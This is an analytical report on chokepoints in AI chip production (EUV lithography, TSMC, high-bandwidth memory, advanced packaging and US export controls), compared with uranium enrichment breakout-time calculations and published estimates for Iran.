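Nikon and Canon fell behind in EUV partly because they were kept out of the consortium that ASML joined. American officials were wary of sharing the national laboratories' work with Japan, then the main competitor of the American chip industry. ASML also had more money to spend on EUV because it had overtaken Nikon in immersion lithography during the 2000s. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML and agreed to help pay for its research. Nikon continued to concentrate on immersion machines, while Canon developed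 nanoimprint lithography, which presses the pattern onto the wafer with a stamp.

Nikon and Canon had to decide whether to spend billions on an EUV machine that only a few customers would buy, when a competitor was already ahead. Their decision to give up doesn't show that they could not have built one at any price. A state that wants chips for strategic reasons doesn't need to make the same commercial calculation. But the two firms had decades of experience in precision optics and a strong domestic supply chain, and the problem was still hard enough to make giving up a reasonable choice.

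### What TSMC adds

An EUV machine performs one kind of step in chipmaking. Making a finished wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to ASML, and DUV machines still print most layers. The fab also has to deposit, etch, polish, clean and measure, using equipment from many companies.

Process integration is the work of making these steps function together. A film that one machine deposits can bend the wafer slightly and misalign the next layer. Heat from a late step can spread atoms that an earlier step placed precisely. An engineer who improves one step may therefore have to adjust several others. Equipment makers can't supply a complete recipe because each chipmaker has its own transistor design and combination of machines.

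The fab then has to reduce defects until enough of the chips work. A simple formula shows why this matters so much for AI processors. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is about:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone chip might measure 1 square centimetre and an AI processor 8, which is close to the largest that a standard machine can print in one exposure. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of the phone chips and 45% of the AI processors would work. With 0.5 defects, 61% of the phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of the AI processors would. These figures are illustrative, and designers can rescue many large chips by switching off the faulty parts. Still, a fab that can make small chips profitably may be unable to make large AI processors at a reasonable cost.

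Engineers lower the defect density, D, by finding defects, tracing each type to a cause and changing the process. The work is slow because a mistake in one of the first layers may not show up until electrical tests at the end of production, months later. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection system can reveal some problems up to six weeks sooner than those tests.

Volume also helps, because a company that processes more wafers sees rare faults sooner and can test more changes. TSMC makes chips for many outside customers, so it learns from a large number of varied designs, and good yields then attract more customers. A new fab starts without this experience even if it has identical machines.

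### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Foundries make chips for other companies to sell. TSMC took about 70% of worldwide foundry revenue in 2025, and Samsung, in second place, took about 7%. Analysts usually estimate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%, although the number depends on which nodes they include and whether they count chips that Intel and Samsung make for themselves. In its 2025 results, ASML described a foundry market where "a single major company leads" and some of the others show signs of recovery.

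Buying EUV machines has not been enough for Samsung or Intel to catch up with TSMC. Samsung was among the first to use EUV in production, in 2018, but has since struggled to match TSMC's yields and keep large customers. Intel led the industry for many years, fell behind after long delays to its 10 nm process, and began volume production with EUV only in 2023. Its 18A process entered production in 2025 and competes at the leading edge, but Intel mostly makes its own chips and has won few big outside orders.

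The adoption of high-NA EUV is better evidence that TSMC's lead does not come from having better machines. According to Fouquet, Intel already runs high-NA machines in high-volume manufacturing and is using them for more layers, Samsung plans to follow in 2028, and TSMC will wait until around 2030. TSMC has kept its lead even though it plans to adopt the most advanced lithography last.

TSMC's 90% share, however, partly reflects commercial advantages rather than technical skill. TSMC doesn't sell chips under its own name, so a designer such as Nvidia can hand over its plans without helping a competitor. Samsung and Intel both sell products that compete with those of potential customers. Moving a chip design to another foundry also takes time and money, which helps TSMC keep orders even when a rival catches up. The technical gap between TSMC and its rivals is therefore probably smaller than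 the sales figures suggest.

Three companies can do leading-edge fabrication, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Each has its own processes, but all three depend on ASML for EUV machines, so they are not fully independent in the way that Pakistan and Urenco are. A state that lost access to TSMC might turn to Samsung or Intel if the South Korean or US government allowed it.

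Japan is trying to become the fourth holder of leading-edge fabrication, and suppliers are cooperating fully. Rapidus, a largely government-funded company, started in 2022, licensed a 2 nm process from IBM and installed its first EUV machine in late 2024. It plans to begin volume production in 2027. If it meets that date, it will have taken about five years to start production, even with money, foreign help and the right to buy any tool. Reaching TSMC's yields will probably take longer.

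## How narrow are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging?

A processor leaves TSMC's fab as a bare piece of silicon called a die. It becomes an AI chip only when a packaging plant connects it to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2024 and 2025, packaging and HBM probably limited AI chip output more than the fabs did.

### Why a fast processor can sit idle

An AI processor has room for only a small part of its data on the die and fetches the rest from memory. Each step of a calculation therefore takes at least as long as the slower of two tasks:

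time = the larger of (calculations / processing speed) and (data moved / memory bandwidth)

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. To generate text, a processor in the simplest case reads all of a model's weights from memory for every token (a word or part of a word). If the weights fill a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM that delivers 1.2 terabytes a second, reading them takes 30 milliseconds, so one user gets at most about 33 tokens a second, however fast the processor calculates. Operators use the spare processing capacity by serving many users with each read of the weights.

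AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces the need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 1994, when William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the name "memory wall" to the problem of processors improving much faster than memory bandwidth. In the mid-2000s, the chip designer AMD began the work that led to HBM, and the Korean company SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013. Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses HBM.

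### How makers build an HBM stack

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, sits in separate packages on a circuit board and sends data through a narrow connection. An HBM stack has 1,024 data lines. In the current HBM3E generation, each line can carry about 9.6 gigabits a second, so a stack can carry about 1,230 gigabytes a second (1,024 × 9.6 / 8). HBM4, the next generation, has 2,048 lines and reaches about 2 terabytes a second, according to All About Circuits.

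To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer etches narrow holes into DRAM wafers and fills them with metal to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and stacks the thinned dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. TechInsights' teardown *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found 12 HBM3E memory dies of 3 gigabytes each on top of a base die. Micron, an American company, made the memory dies on a process that does not use EUV, so HBM3E does not depend on ASML's monopoly the way leading processors do.

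Thin dies bend and crack easily, thousands of tiny connections have to line up at every level, and heat from the lower dies has to escape through the ones above. Yield also falls as the stack gets taller. If each layer (the die and its bond) works with probability p, a stack of n layers has a yield of pⁿ.

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
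| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

At a 90% yield per layer, nearly three-quarters of 12-layer stacks fail, and one bad layer can waste eleven good ones. Makers reduce these losses by testing dies before stacking them and adding spare connections. Tall stacks are difficult even for the leading makers. SK Hynix told investors that shorter stacks were a way to get more finished units from the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

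### How CoWoS joins memory and processor

Eight HBM stacks together have more than 8,000 data lines, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry to one processor. TSMC's CoWoS instead runs these lines through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring under the processor and memory. According to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026), the plant first bonds the processor and memory side by side onto the interposer with microscopic solder bumps, then bonds the interposer to a larger base called the substrate.

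The interposer's wires are much coarser than the circuits on the processor, so older lithography machines can print them. Making the package large is harder, because silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package and break its connections. TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and claims yields above 98%.

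High packaging yield is valuable because a failed package usually wastes the processor and all its memory, which is 96 memory dies in a package with eight 12-layer stacks. A company needs about 2% more processors and memory than it will sell if the yield is 98%, and 43% more if it is 70%.

### What Epoch AI's estimates show

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. A fuller version of the method gives slightly lower estimates of about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for advanced dies.

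To estimate demand, Epoch AI started with the number of chips each company sold, which it inferred mostly from revenue. It added chips that companies had made but not yet sold, then multiplied the totals by the amount of silicon, memory and packaging in each type of chip, allowing for failures. It dated the demand about two months earlier than the sales, because a factory uses the parts well before the finished chip is sold.

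Epoch AI estimated the total supply of each component from a different source. For processor dies, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm families by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity. For CoWoS, it used analysts' estimates of capacity, and for HBM, Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole market in 2025. Few of these inputs are public, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with different values. Its estimate that Nvidia bought 69% of HBM is close to TrendForce's 68%, but the two may not be independent, because analysts in this field often draw on the same disclosures.

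HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI designers would take most of the supply even in a year with plenty to spare. A high share therefore does not prove that a component was scarce. The quarterly figures are better evidence. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, but only 83 to 86% for the rest of 2025, after TSMC had expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that processor dies were easier to get because an AI company could outbid phone makers for existing capacity. Epoch AI expects that to change as AI chips move to the 3 nm node.

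Spending followed the same pattern. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The designers' total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If every cost estimate were wrong in the least favourable direction, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start or as low as 54% at the end. The rise is probably still real, because errors in the assumed prices would tend to affect the estimates for both dates.

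### A shortage is not always a chokepoint

A component is in shortage when buyers want more of it than current suppliers can make. High prices usually end a shortage by funding new factories, but they end a chokepoint only if a newcomer masters the production step, which can take many years. The end of a shortage also doesn't directly help a state that suppliers still refuse to sell to.

Packaging was mostly a shortage, though it looked like a chokepoint in early 2025. In the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI used, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The analysts expected 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC has also announced packaging plants in Arizona. ASML, by comparison, sold only about 9% more EUV machines in 2025 than in 2024.

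TSMC's expansion shows that a company that already knows the process can add capacity quickly, but its rivals are better evidence of whether other companies can do the same work. Intel's method, EMIB, puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a full interposer, which could make it cheaper. Intel has used EMIB in its own products for years and is preparing a newer version, EMIB-T, for customers who plan to increase production in 2027. TrendForce cautions that its performance and reliability at scale are still unproven.

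The Taiwanese assembly firms ASE and SPIL, which belong to the same group, sell comparable methods, as does Samsung. At least four separate groups therefore have the basic technology, though no other group has matched TSMC's volume for the largest AI chips. They are possible alternatives for Nvidia but much less useful to a Chinese company under American sanctions, because the US government can restrict sales by all four.

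The HBM market is harder to enter. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. SK Hynix and Samsung are Korean, and Micron is American. HBM is made by stacking DRAM, so an HBM maker must first produce competitive DRAM, and after decades of competition few companies do. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. The money is likely to add capacity mainly at these three companies, so HBM could remain a chokepoint even if it is no longer scarce.

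The shortage has nevertheless helped to finance one newcomer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and the company most likely to replace the HBM that China cannot buy legally. Memory makers moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025 as a result. CXMT, which sells mainly ordinary DRAM, made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss in the same period of 2025, and is building new factories.

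### The American control on HBM

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted HBM sales to China in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions, and Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in the meantime. The bureau justified the restriction on the grounds that HBM is important for advanced AI models, which have military uses.

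The control covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For a typical footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres, the threshold is about 242 gigabytes a second. The slowest second-generation stacks (HBM2) deliver about 256, so the rule covers nearly everything an AI chip designer would want. HBM3E delivers about five times the threshold.

An American rule can apply to Korean factories because they use American technology. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, HBM stacks made abroad fall under US jurisdiction if they meet the product and end-user tests of an existing rule on foreign-made goods. Some exports qualify for an exception under set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the exporter to have its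 headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country and no ultimate parent in China or another restricted destination.

The bureau also tried to make Chinese production harder. Its earlier definition of advanced DRAM depended on the spacing of features on the chip, so a factory could stack less advanced dies without meeting that definition. The new definition is based on memory capacity per square millimetre of the whole stack, which rises with every added layer. American suppliers need a licence to equip Chinese factories that make chips above the new limit.

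The United States can control HBM separately because makers sell it as a finished stack before packaging. But the December rule did not restrict HBM already built into an AI chip. AI Frontiers describes reports that several Taiwanese companies exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung's memory to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The consultancy SemiAnalysis believes this trade has since stopped.

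A further rule in January 2025 gave packaging firms a role in enforcement. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that exporters must presume certain advanced chips are controlled unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have an eligible packager outside China attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher if the package contains no HBM.

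The December control seems to have had an effect. Epoch AI estimates that the share of HBM going to anyone other than the four American designers fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2024 to 15% in the first quarter of 2025, though some of the drop reflects the end of the rush to stockpile and higher American demand. Nearly two years later, prices also suggest an effect. Reuters' sources say HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels, and four Chinese chip designers, including Huawei, have raised prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand.

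### How far Chinese makers have come

Announcements have been a poor guide to Chinese HBM output. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2 about two years early (*China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*). But in late 2026, Tom's Hardware concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

CXMT had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E by August 2026, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. In October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months. They put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the memory performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

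Estimates of how far CXMT trails SK Hynix and Samsung range from about two to five years, depending on the measure. SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT's first small run. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. The longer estimate is probably the better guide to when CXMT could match its rivals' current yields and volumes, though by then those rivals will have moved on from HBM4.

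The low yield may come mainly from making the memory dies rather than stacking them. HardverFokusz's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, gives yields of 30% for wafer production and 70% for the later steps, which multiply to about 21%. The item cites no source for the split, so it is weak evidence, but it fits Tom's Hardware's 2024 view that assembling a stack is easier than making the most advanced DRAM. If the split is right, American and allied controls on wafer equipment hold CXMT back more than a lack of packaging skill does.

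Low yields raise costs without making production impossible. A million AI chips a year, with eight stacks of eight dies each, would need 64 million working dies. If a wafer holds about 500 dies and a quarter of them end up in usable stacks, CXMT would need about 43,000 wafers a month, out of the roughly 300,000 its three fabs can make. But it would also need enough equipment to make the vias, thin the wafers and stack the dies, and it would give up profitable sales of ordinary memory. In February 2026, AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese makers could supply enough HBM for about 600,000 AI chips that year. That looks too high because production started late.

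Other Chinese HBM projects are harder to judge. Huawei launched an AI card in March 2026 with 112 gigabytes of its own HBM but has not disclosed who makes the memory. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but no production has been confirmed.

China's packaging industry has been able to join processors to HBM for some time, since Huawei sells AI chips that contain both. Little evidence is available on its yields. AI Frontiers assumed for its forecast that 70% of packaged chips would work. Tongfu, a Chinese assembly firm, has reportedly made HBM2 samples, although in its own filings it mentions packaging only ordinary DRAM and flash memory.

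CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. The plant will cost at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and CXMT aims to finish it by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a planned capacity of 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant could supply fewer than 4,000 AI chips a month, at eight stacks per chip. If a unit is a wafer, which holds hundreds of dies, the plant could supply many times more.

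## How is breakout time calculated, and does chipmaking have an equivalent?

For enrichment, analysts use breakout time, which is how long a state would need after deciding to make a bomb to produce enough weapon-grade material for one. It depends on how much separative work the material requires, how much of that work the state has already done, and how fast its plant can do the rest. The number of states and firms that can perform a supply-chain step doesn't show how quickly a state with its own plant could use it.

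### How separative work adds up

An enrichment plant divides its uranium feed into an enriched product and a waste stream called tails, which still contains some U-235. The separative work for the job is:

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. V is the value function, which depends only on N, the fraction of U-235 in each stream:

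V(N) = (2N − 1) × ln(N / (1 − N))

The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The function follows from the requirement that a machine's separative power should not depend on the material passing through it, which Alexander Glaser (2008) sets out in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*. A single number can therefore describe a plant's capacity, whether it is making reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium.

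Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium at 0.72% and leaves 0.4% in the tails. To balance the U-235, it needs 280 kg of feed and leaves 279 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.856 for the feed, which gives about 169 SWU. Glaser's total is 165 SWU per kilogram, within 3% of that.

The total also depends on the tails level, which is the concentration of U-235 left in the discarded uranium. A lower tails level requires less ore but more separative work. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an analysis for the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) assume tails of 0.3% and arrive at about 200 SWU per kilogram. A state with plenty of uranium but few centrifuges would choose a higher tails level to save time.

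Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. In Glaser's calculation, a plant has done about 68% of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium by the time the material reaches 3.5% U-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. The share rises to 91% at 20% enrichment and 98% at 60%. The later steps take less work because the plant has already removed most of the U-238. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, compared with about 28 at 3.5% enrichment and four at 20%.

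### What counts as enough for a bomb

Most breakout estimates take their target from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, which defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". That amount is 25 kg of contained U-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 8 kg for plutonium. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 comes with nearly 3 kg of U-238, but many analysts ignore the U-238 and use 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as the target.

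Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the IAEA uses a significant quantity to help decide how often to inspect a plant, so that nobody can divert that much material between visits. The figure includes losses in processing, so it is not the minimum for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its budget could hardly support.

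Breakout estimates depend on how much uranium a weapon is assumed to need, which is uncertain. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon, including processing losses, but note that some experts think a state could use much less if it accepted a smaller explosion. Halving the assumed amount halves the estimated enrichment time.

### How the starting stock changes the time

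Suppose a plant has a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year, about 7% of what it takes to fuel one large power reactor. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium would take 4,125 SWU, at 165 SWU per kilogram. The table applies Glaser's shares and feed quantities to four starting materials.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Time at 10,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
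| Natural uranium | 7,000 kg | 4,125 SWU | 5 months |
| 3.5% enriched | 800 kg | 1,310 SWU | 48 days |
| 20% enriched | 115 kg | 380 SWU | 14 days |
| 60% enriched | 38 kg | 99 SWU | under 4 days |

These are minimum times because they assume that the plant runs continuously at full capacity and that preparing it for the new task takes no time. Doubling the plant's capacity would halve them. Starting with 60% enriched uranium instead of natural uranium cuts the time to about one-fortieth.

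A large stock of reactor-grade uranium helps more than the table indicates, because the operator can waste some of it. Glaser calculates that a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year could make more than 100 kg of weapon-grade uranium in a year from ample 3.5% material, compared with about 30 kg from natural uranium. He concludes that civilian programmes should keep their stocks of enriched uranium gas as small as possible.

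The 2015 nuclear accord between Iran and six major powers capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 200 kg of uranium, or a quarter of what one bomb would need. According to Lincy and Milhollin, it also limited the main enrichment plant at Natanz to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Based on past performance, these could deliver about 4,000 SWU a year, close to the total needed for one bomb starting from natural uranium. These figures are consistent with the official American estimate, reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), that the accord would keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

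### Published estimates for Iran before June 2025

The United States left the accord in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, 184.1 kg enriched up to 20%, and about 6 tonnes enriched up to 5%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). These figures are partly estimates, based on Iran's declarations and the plants' past operation as well as on inspections, which stopped that day.

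Every 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of U-235, so the stock amounted to about ten significant quantities. Iran also had far more enrichment capacity than the accord allowed. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that Natanz and Fordow, its two main enrichment sites, could together deliver about 130 SWU a day, or 47,000 a year. That is only a third of what one large reactor needs, but at this rate Iran could have made enough material for one bomb from natural uranium in about a month.

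Starting from the 60% stock, Lincy and Milhollin calculate that Iran might have enriched enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two. Some of their assumptions are cautious. They assume that the 60% material averages 54%, because the IAEA reports only the upper limit, and that the newer centrifuges produce less than their nominal output. At 96 SWU per weapon, enriching enough for five would take less than four days at full capacity, so their estimate of a week allows some time for delays.

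Other estimates are similar. The US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in May 2025 that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for its first bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Israeli institute INSS (2025) reported professional assessments that Iran could enrich its whole 60% stock to weapon grade in less than two weeks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculated that Fordow alone could turn Iran's smaller February stock into 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium in three weeks, enough for seven weapons. This agreement is unsurprising because all these estimates use the same IAEA data and similar arithmetic.

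Breakout time cannot be calculated when the inputs are unknown. For the first time in more than 15 years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) published no breakout estimate after the June 2025 strikes. It could not establish how many centrifuges had survived or whether Iran could still access its uranium, and said any figure would be speculation.

### What breakout time leaves out

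After enrichment, a weapon programme still has to turn the uranium gas into metal parts, and it needs explosives, detonators and firing equipment that work together. Experts disagree much more about how long these steps would have taken Iran than about the enrichment time.

At one extreme, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, believed Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that relies partly on leaks. American intelligence estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks for the uranium and at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon. In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald in May 2026, sources said the American estimate for the whole process was three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. In 2022, a State Department official estimated about a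 year for the weapon work alone.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a weapon. A device that explodes in a test tunnel or arrives by truck is easier to build than a missile warhead. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran's breakout time was zero once it held 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, because it could make an explosive from that material without further enrichment. They still expected Iran to need up to six months to test a device or deploy a crude weapon, and a year or two to put one on a missile.

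The 15-day estimate also seems to depend on almost everything else being ready. The IAEA's planning figures allow one to three weeks to convert HEU compounds into finished metal parts. These figures apply only if the necessary plants exist, engineers have tested the process, and the rest of the device is complete, and they exclude assembly time. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports have indicated that Iran had neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system. Several months is therefore a more plausible estimate than 15 days, though Iran could have made progress that outsiders did not see.

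A state can enrich uranium and prepare the other parts at the same time, so the total is roughly:

time to a bomb = the larger of (enrichment time, time to prepare the other parts) + time to make the metal parts and assemble the device

In 2015 American officials estimated that enrichment and the weapon work would each take Iran about a year. By 2025 enrichment would have taken only about a week, so the weapon work determined how soon Iran could have a bomb. Reducing enrichment to a day would have made almost no difference. Politicians sometimes confuse the enrichment time with the time needed to make a weapon. In March 2026 President Trump suggested that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon, a claim rejected by experts in Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026).

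Breakout time is still useful as a measure of warning. Inspectors can watch a declared enrichment plant, but Lincy and Milhollin point out that a state can make a weapon's other components in laboratories that are hard to detect. Enrichment may be the last stage at which outsiders can see progress and respond. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in negotiations, a more modest purpose than predicting when a bomb will be ready.

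Even as a measure of warning, breakout time assumes that the state will use its declared plants. The US government has judged that Iran would be more likely to use secret ones. Lincy and Milhollin say no country has ever diverted inspected material and raced for a bomb, probably because it would risk detection and an attack. They estimate that a hidden plant with a capacity of 12,000 SWU a year would need at least four months to enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon, but only days or weeks if Iran could supply it with some of its uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%.

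### A formula for chips

The closest chip equivalent is the time a state needs to make a chosen number of AI chips with the factories and stocks it has. A finished chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so monthly output is the smallest of three quantities:

- wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip
- HBM stacks / stacks per chip
- packaging capacity, in good packages

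A hypothetical state has a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds 60 large dies, half of them work, and each chip uses two, so the fab can make enough dies for 150,000 chips a month. Each chip also needs eight HBM stacks, and the state has 800,000 stacks a month. It can package 120,000 chips a month. The table shows the state's output and how three changes would affect it.

| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the HBM allows | Chips packaging allows | Finished chips a month |
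|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 150,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Die yield rises to 70% | 210,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| HBM supply doubles | 150,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM and packaging both double | 150,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 | 150,000 |

Even a large improvement in the fab adds no output while memory is the limit. Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 20%, because packaging then becomes the limit. Suppliers can therefore restrict the state's total output by denying it any one input. They lack this advantage with fissile material, because a state blocked on the uranium route can turn to plutonium.

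Chips also take much longer than enriched uranium to start coming out. Glaser finds that a centrifuge plant's output settles within days of a change in the feed. If the hypothetical state needs four months in the fab (ASML's upper figure is six) and two for packaging and testing, its first chips appear after six months. At 100,000 chips a month, it reaches a target of one million about 16 months from the start.

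This delay has a benefit for a state that suddenly loses access to a foreign fab or to spare parts. The hypothetical fab has about 40,000 wafers in progress at any time, enough for up to 600,000 chips if it can finish them and obtain the memory the chips need.

### Patel's estimate for one gigawatt

AI companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity a data centre draws. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel, who founded the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated what it takes to make the chips for one gigawatt of capacity. He gave round figures for Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips due in late 2026.

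One gigawatt takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3 nm node, 6,000 on 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year. One gigawatt a year therefore needs about 3.5 EUV machines.

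This figure is the closest chipmaking equivalent of 165 SWU per kilogram, but it is much less certain because it depends heavily on the assumed machine speed. ASML's rated speed of 220 wafers an hour is nearly three times Patel's, and at that speed 1.2 machines would be enough. Patel's rate is probably more realistic for the machines in use, since many are older and production wafers can need more light than the rated speed assumes.

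Patel's total also includes about 0.9 million passes outside the 3 nm wafers, nearly all of them for memory. Micron makes HBM3E, an older memory, without EUV, so a state that accepted HBM3E could avoid most of those passes. Its chips would then move data more slowly, so it might need more of them.

Patel's estimate shows how much depends on a few machines. He estimates that the 3.5 EUV machines needed to equip one gigawatt a year cost $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At that rate, a state that obtained ten machines and everything else it needed could equip nearly 3 gigawatts a year.

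### Stockpiled dies and memory

A stock of finished dies lets a state skip the fab, much as a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5% lets it skip most of the enrichment work. Suppose the hypothetical state has a million good dies in storage, enough for 500,000 chips. It can start packaging at once and have its first chips in two months instead of six. If it also has 4 million HBM stacks, only packaging limits its output, and it can finish all 500,000 chips in a little over six months. Without either stock, it would need 11 months.

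Huawei appears to have used this method. Analysts and journalists have reported that it obtained many dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in late 2024, and that it bought HBM in bulk before the American restrictions took effect. The size of both stocks is uncertain because the public figures are outsiders' estimates. The reports still matter for forecasts of Chinese output, because a company that assembles old dies can announce a rise in chip production even if Chinese fabs have not improved.

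Stored dies help less than stored uranium in one respect, because a fab with dies to spare can't switch to making HBM or packages. A centrifuge plant can do separative work at any level of enrichment, so a state that starts with 60% uranium can devote its whole capacity to the last 2% of the work. A stock of dies is useful only if the state also has enough HBM and packaging to turn them into chips. If the hypothetical state had a million dies but no stored memory, it would still finish only 100,000 chips a month.

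### There is no significant quantity of chips

A breakout calculation needs a defined endpoint. For uranium, the endpoint is 25 kg of U-235. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by Moore, says this value has not changed since the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980. The figure is debatable, but the dispute is over a factor of two or three, and the physics does not change from year to year.

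Chips have no comparable threshold. A gigawatt is a convenient unit for planning data centres, but a state with half a gigawatt can still train and run AI models. Any threshold would also have to fall as software improves. Patel says an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with the much weaker GPT-4.

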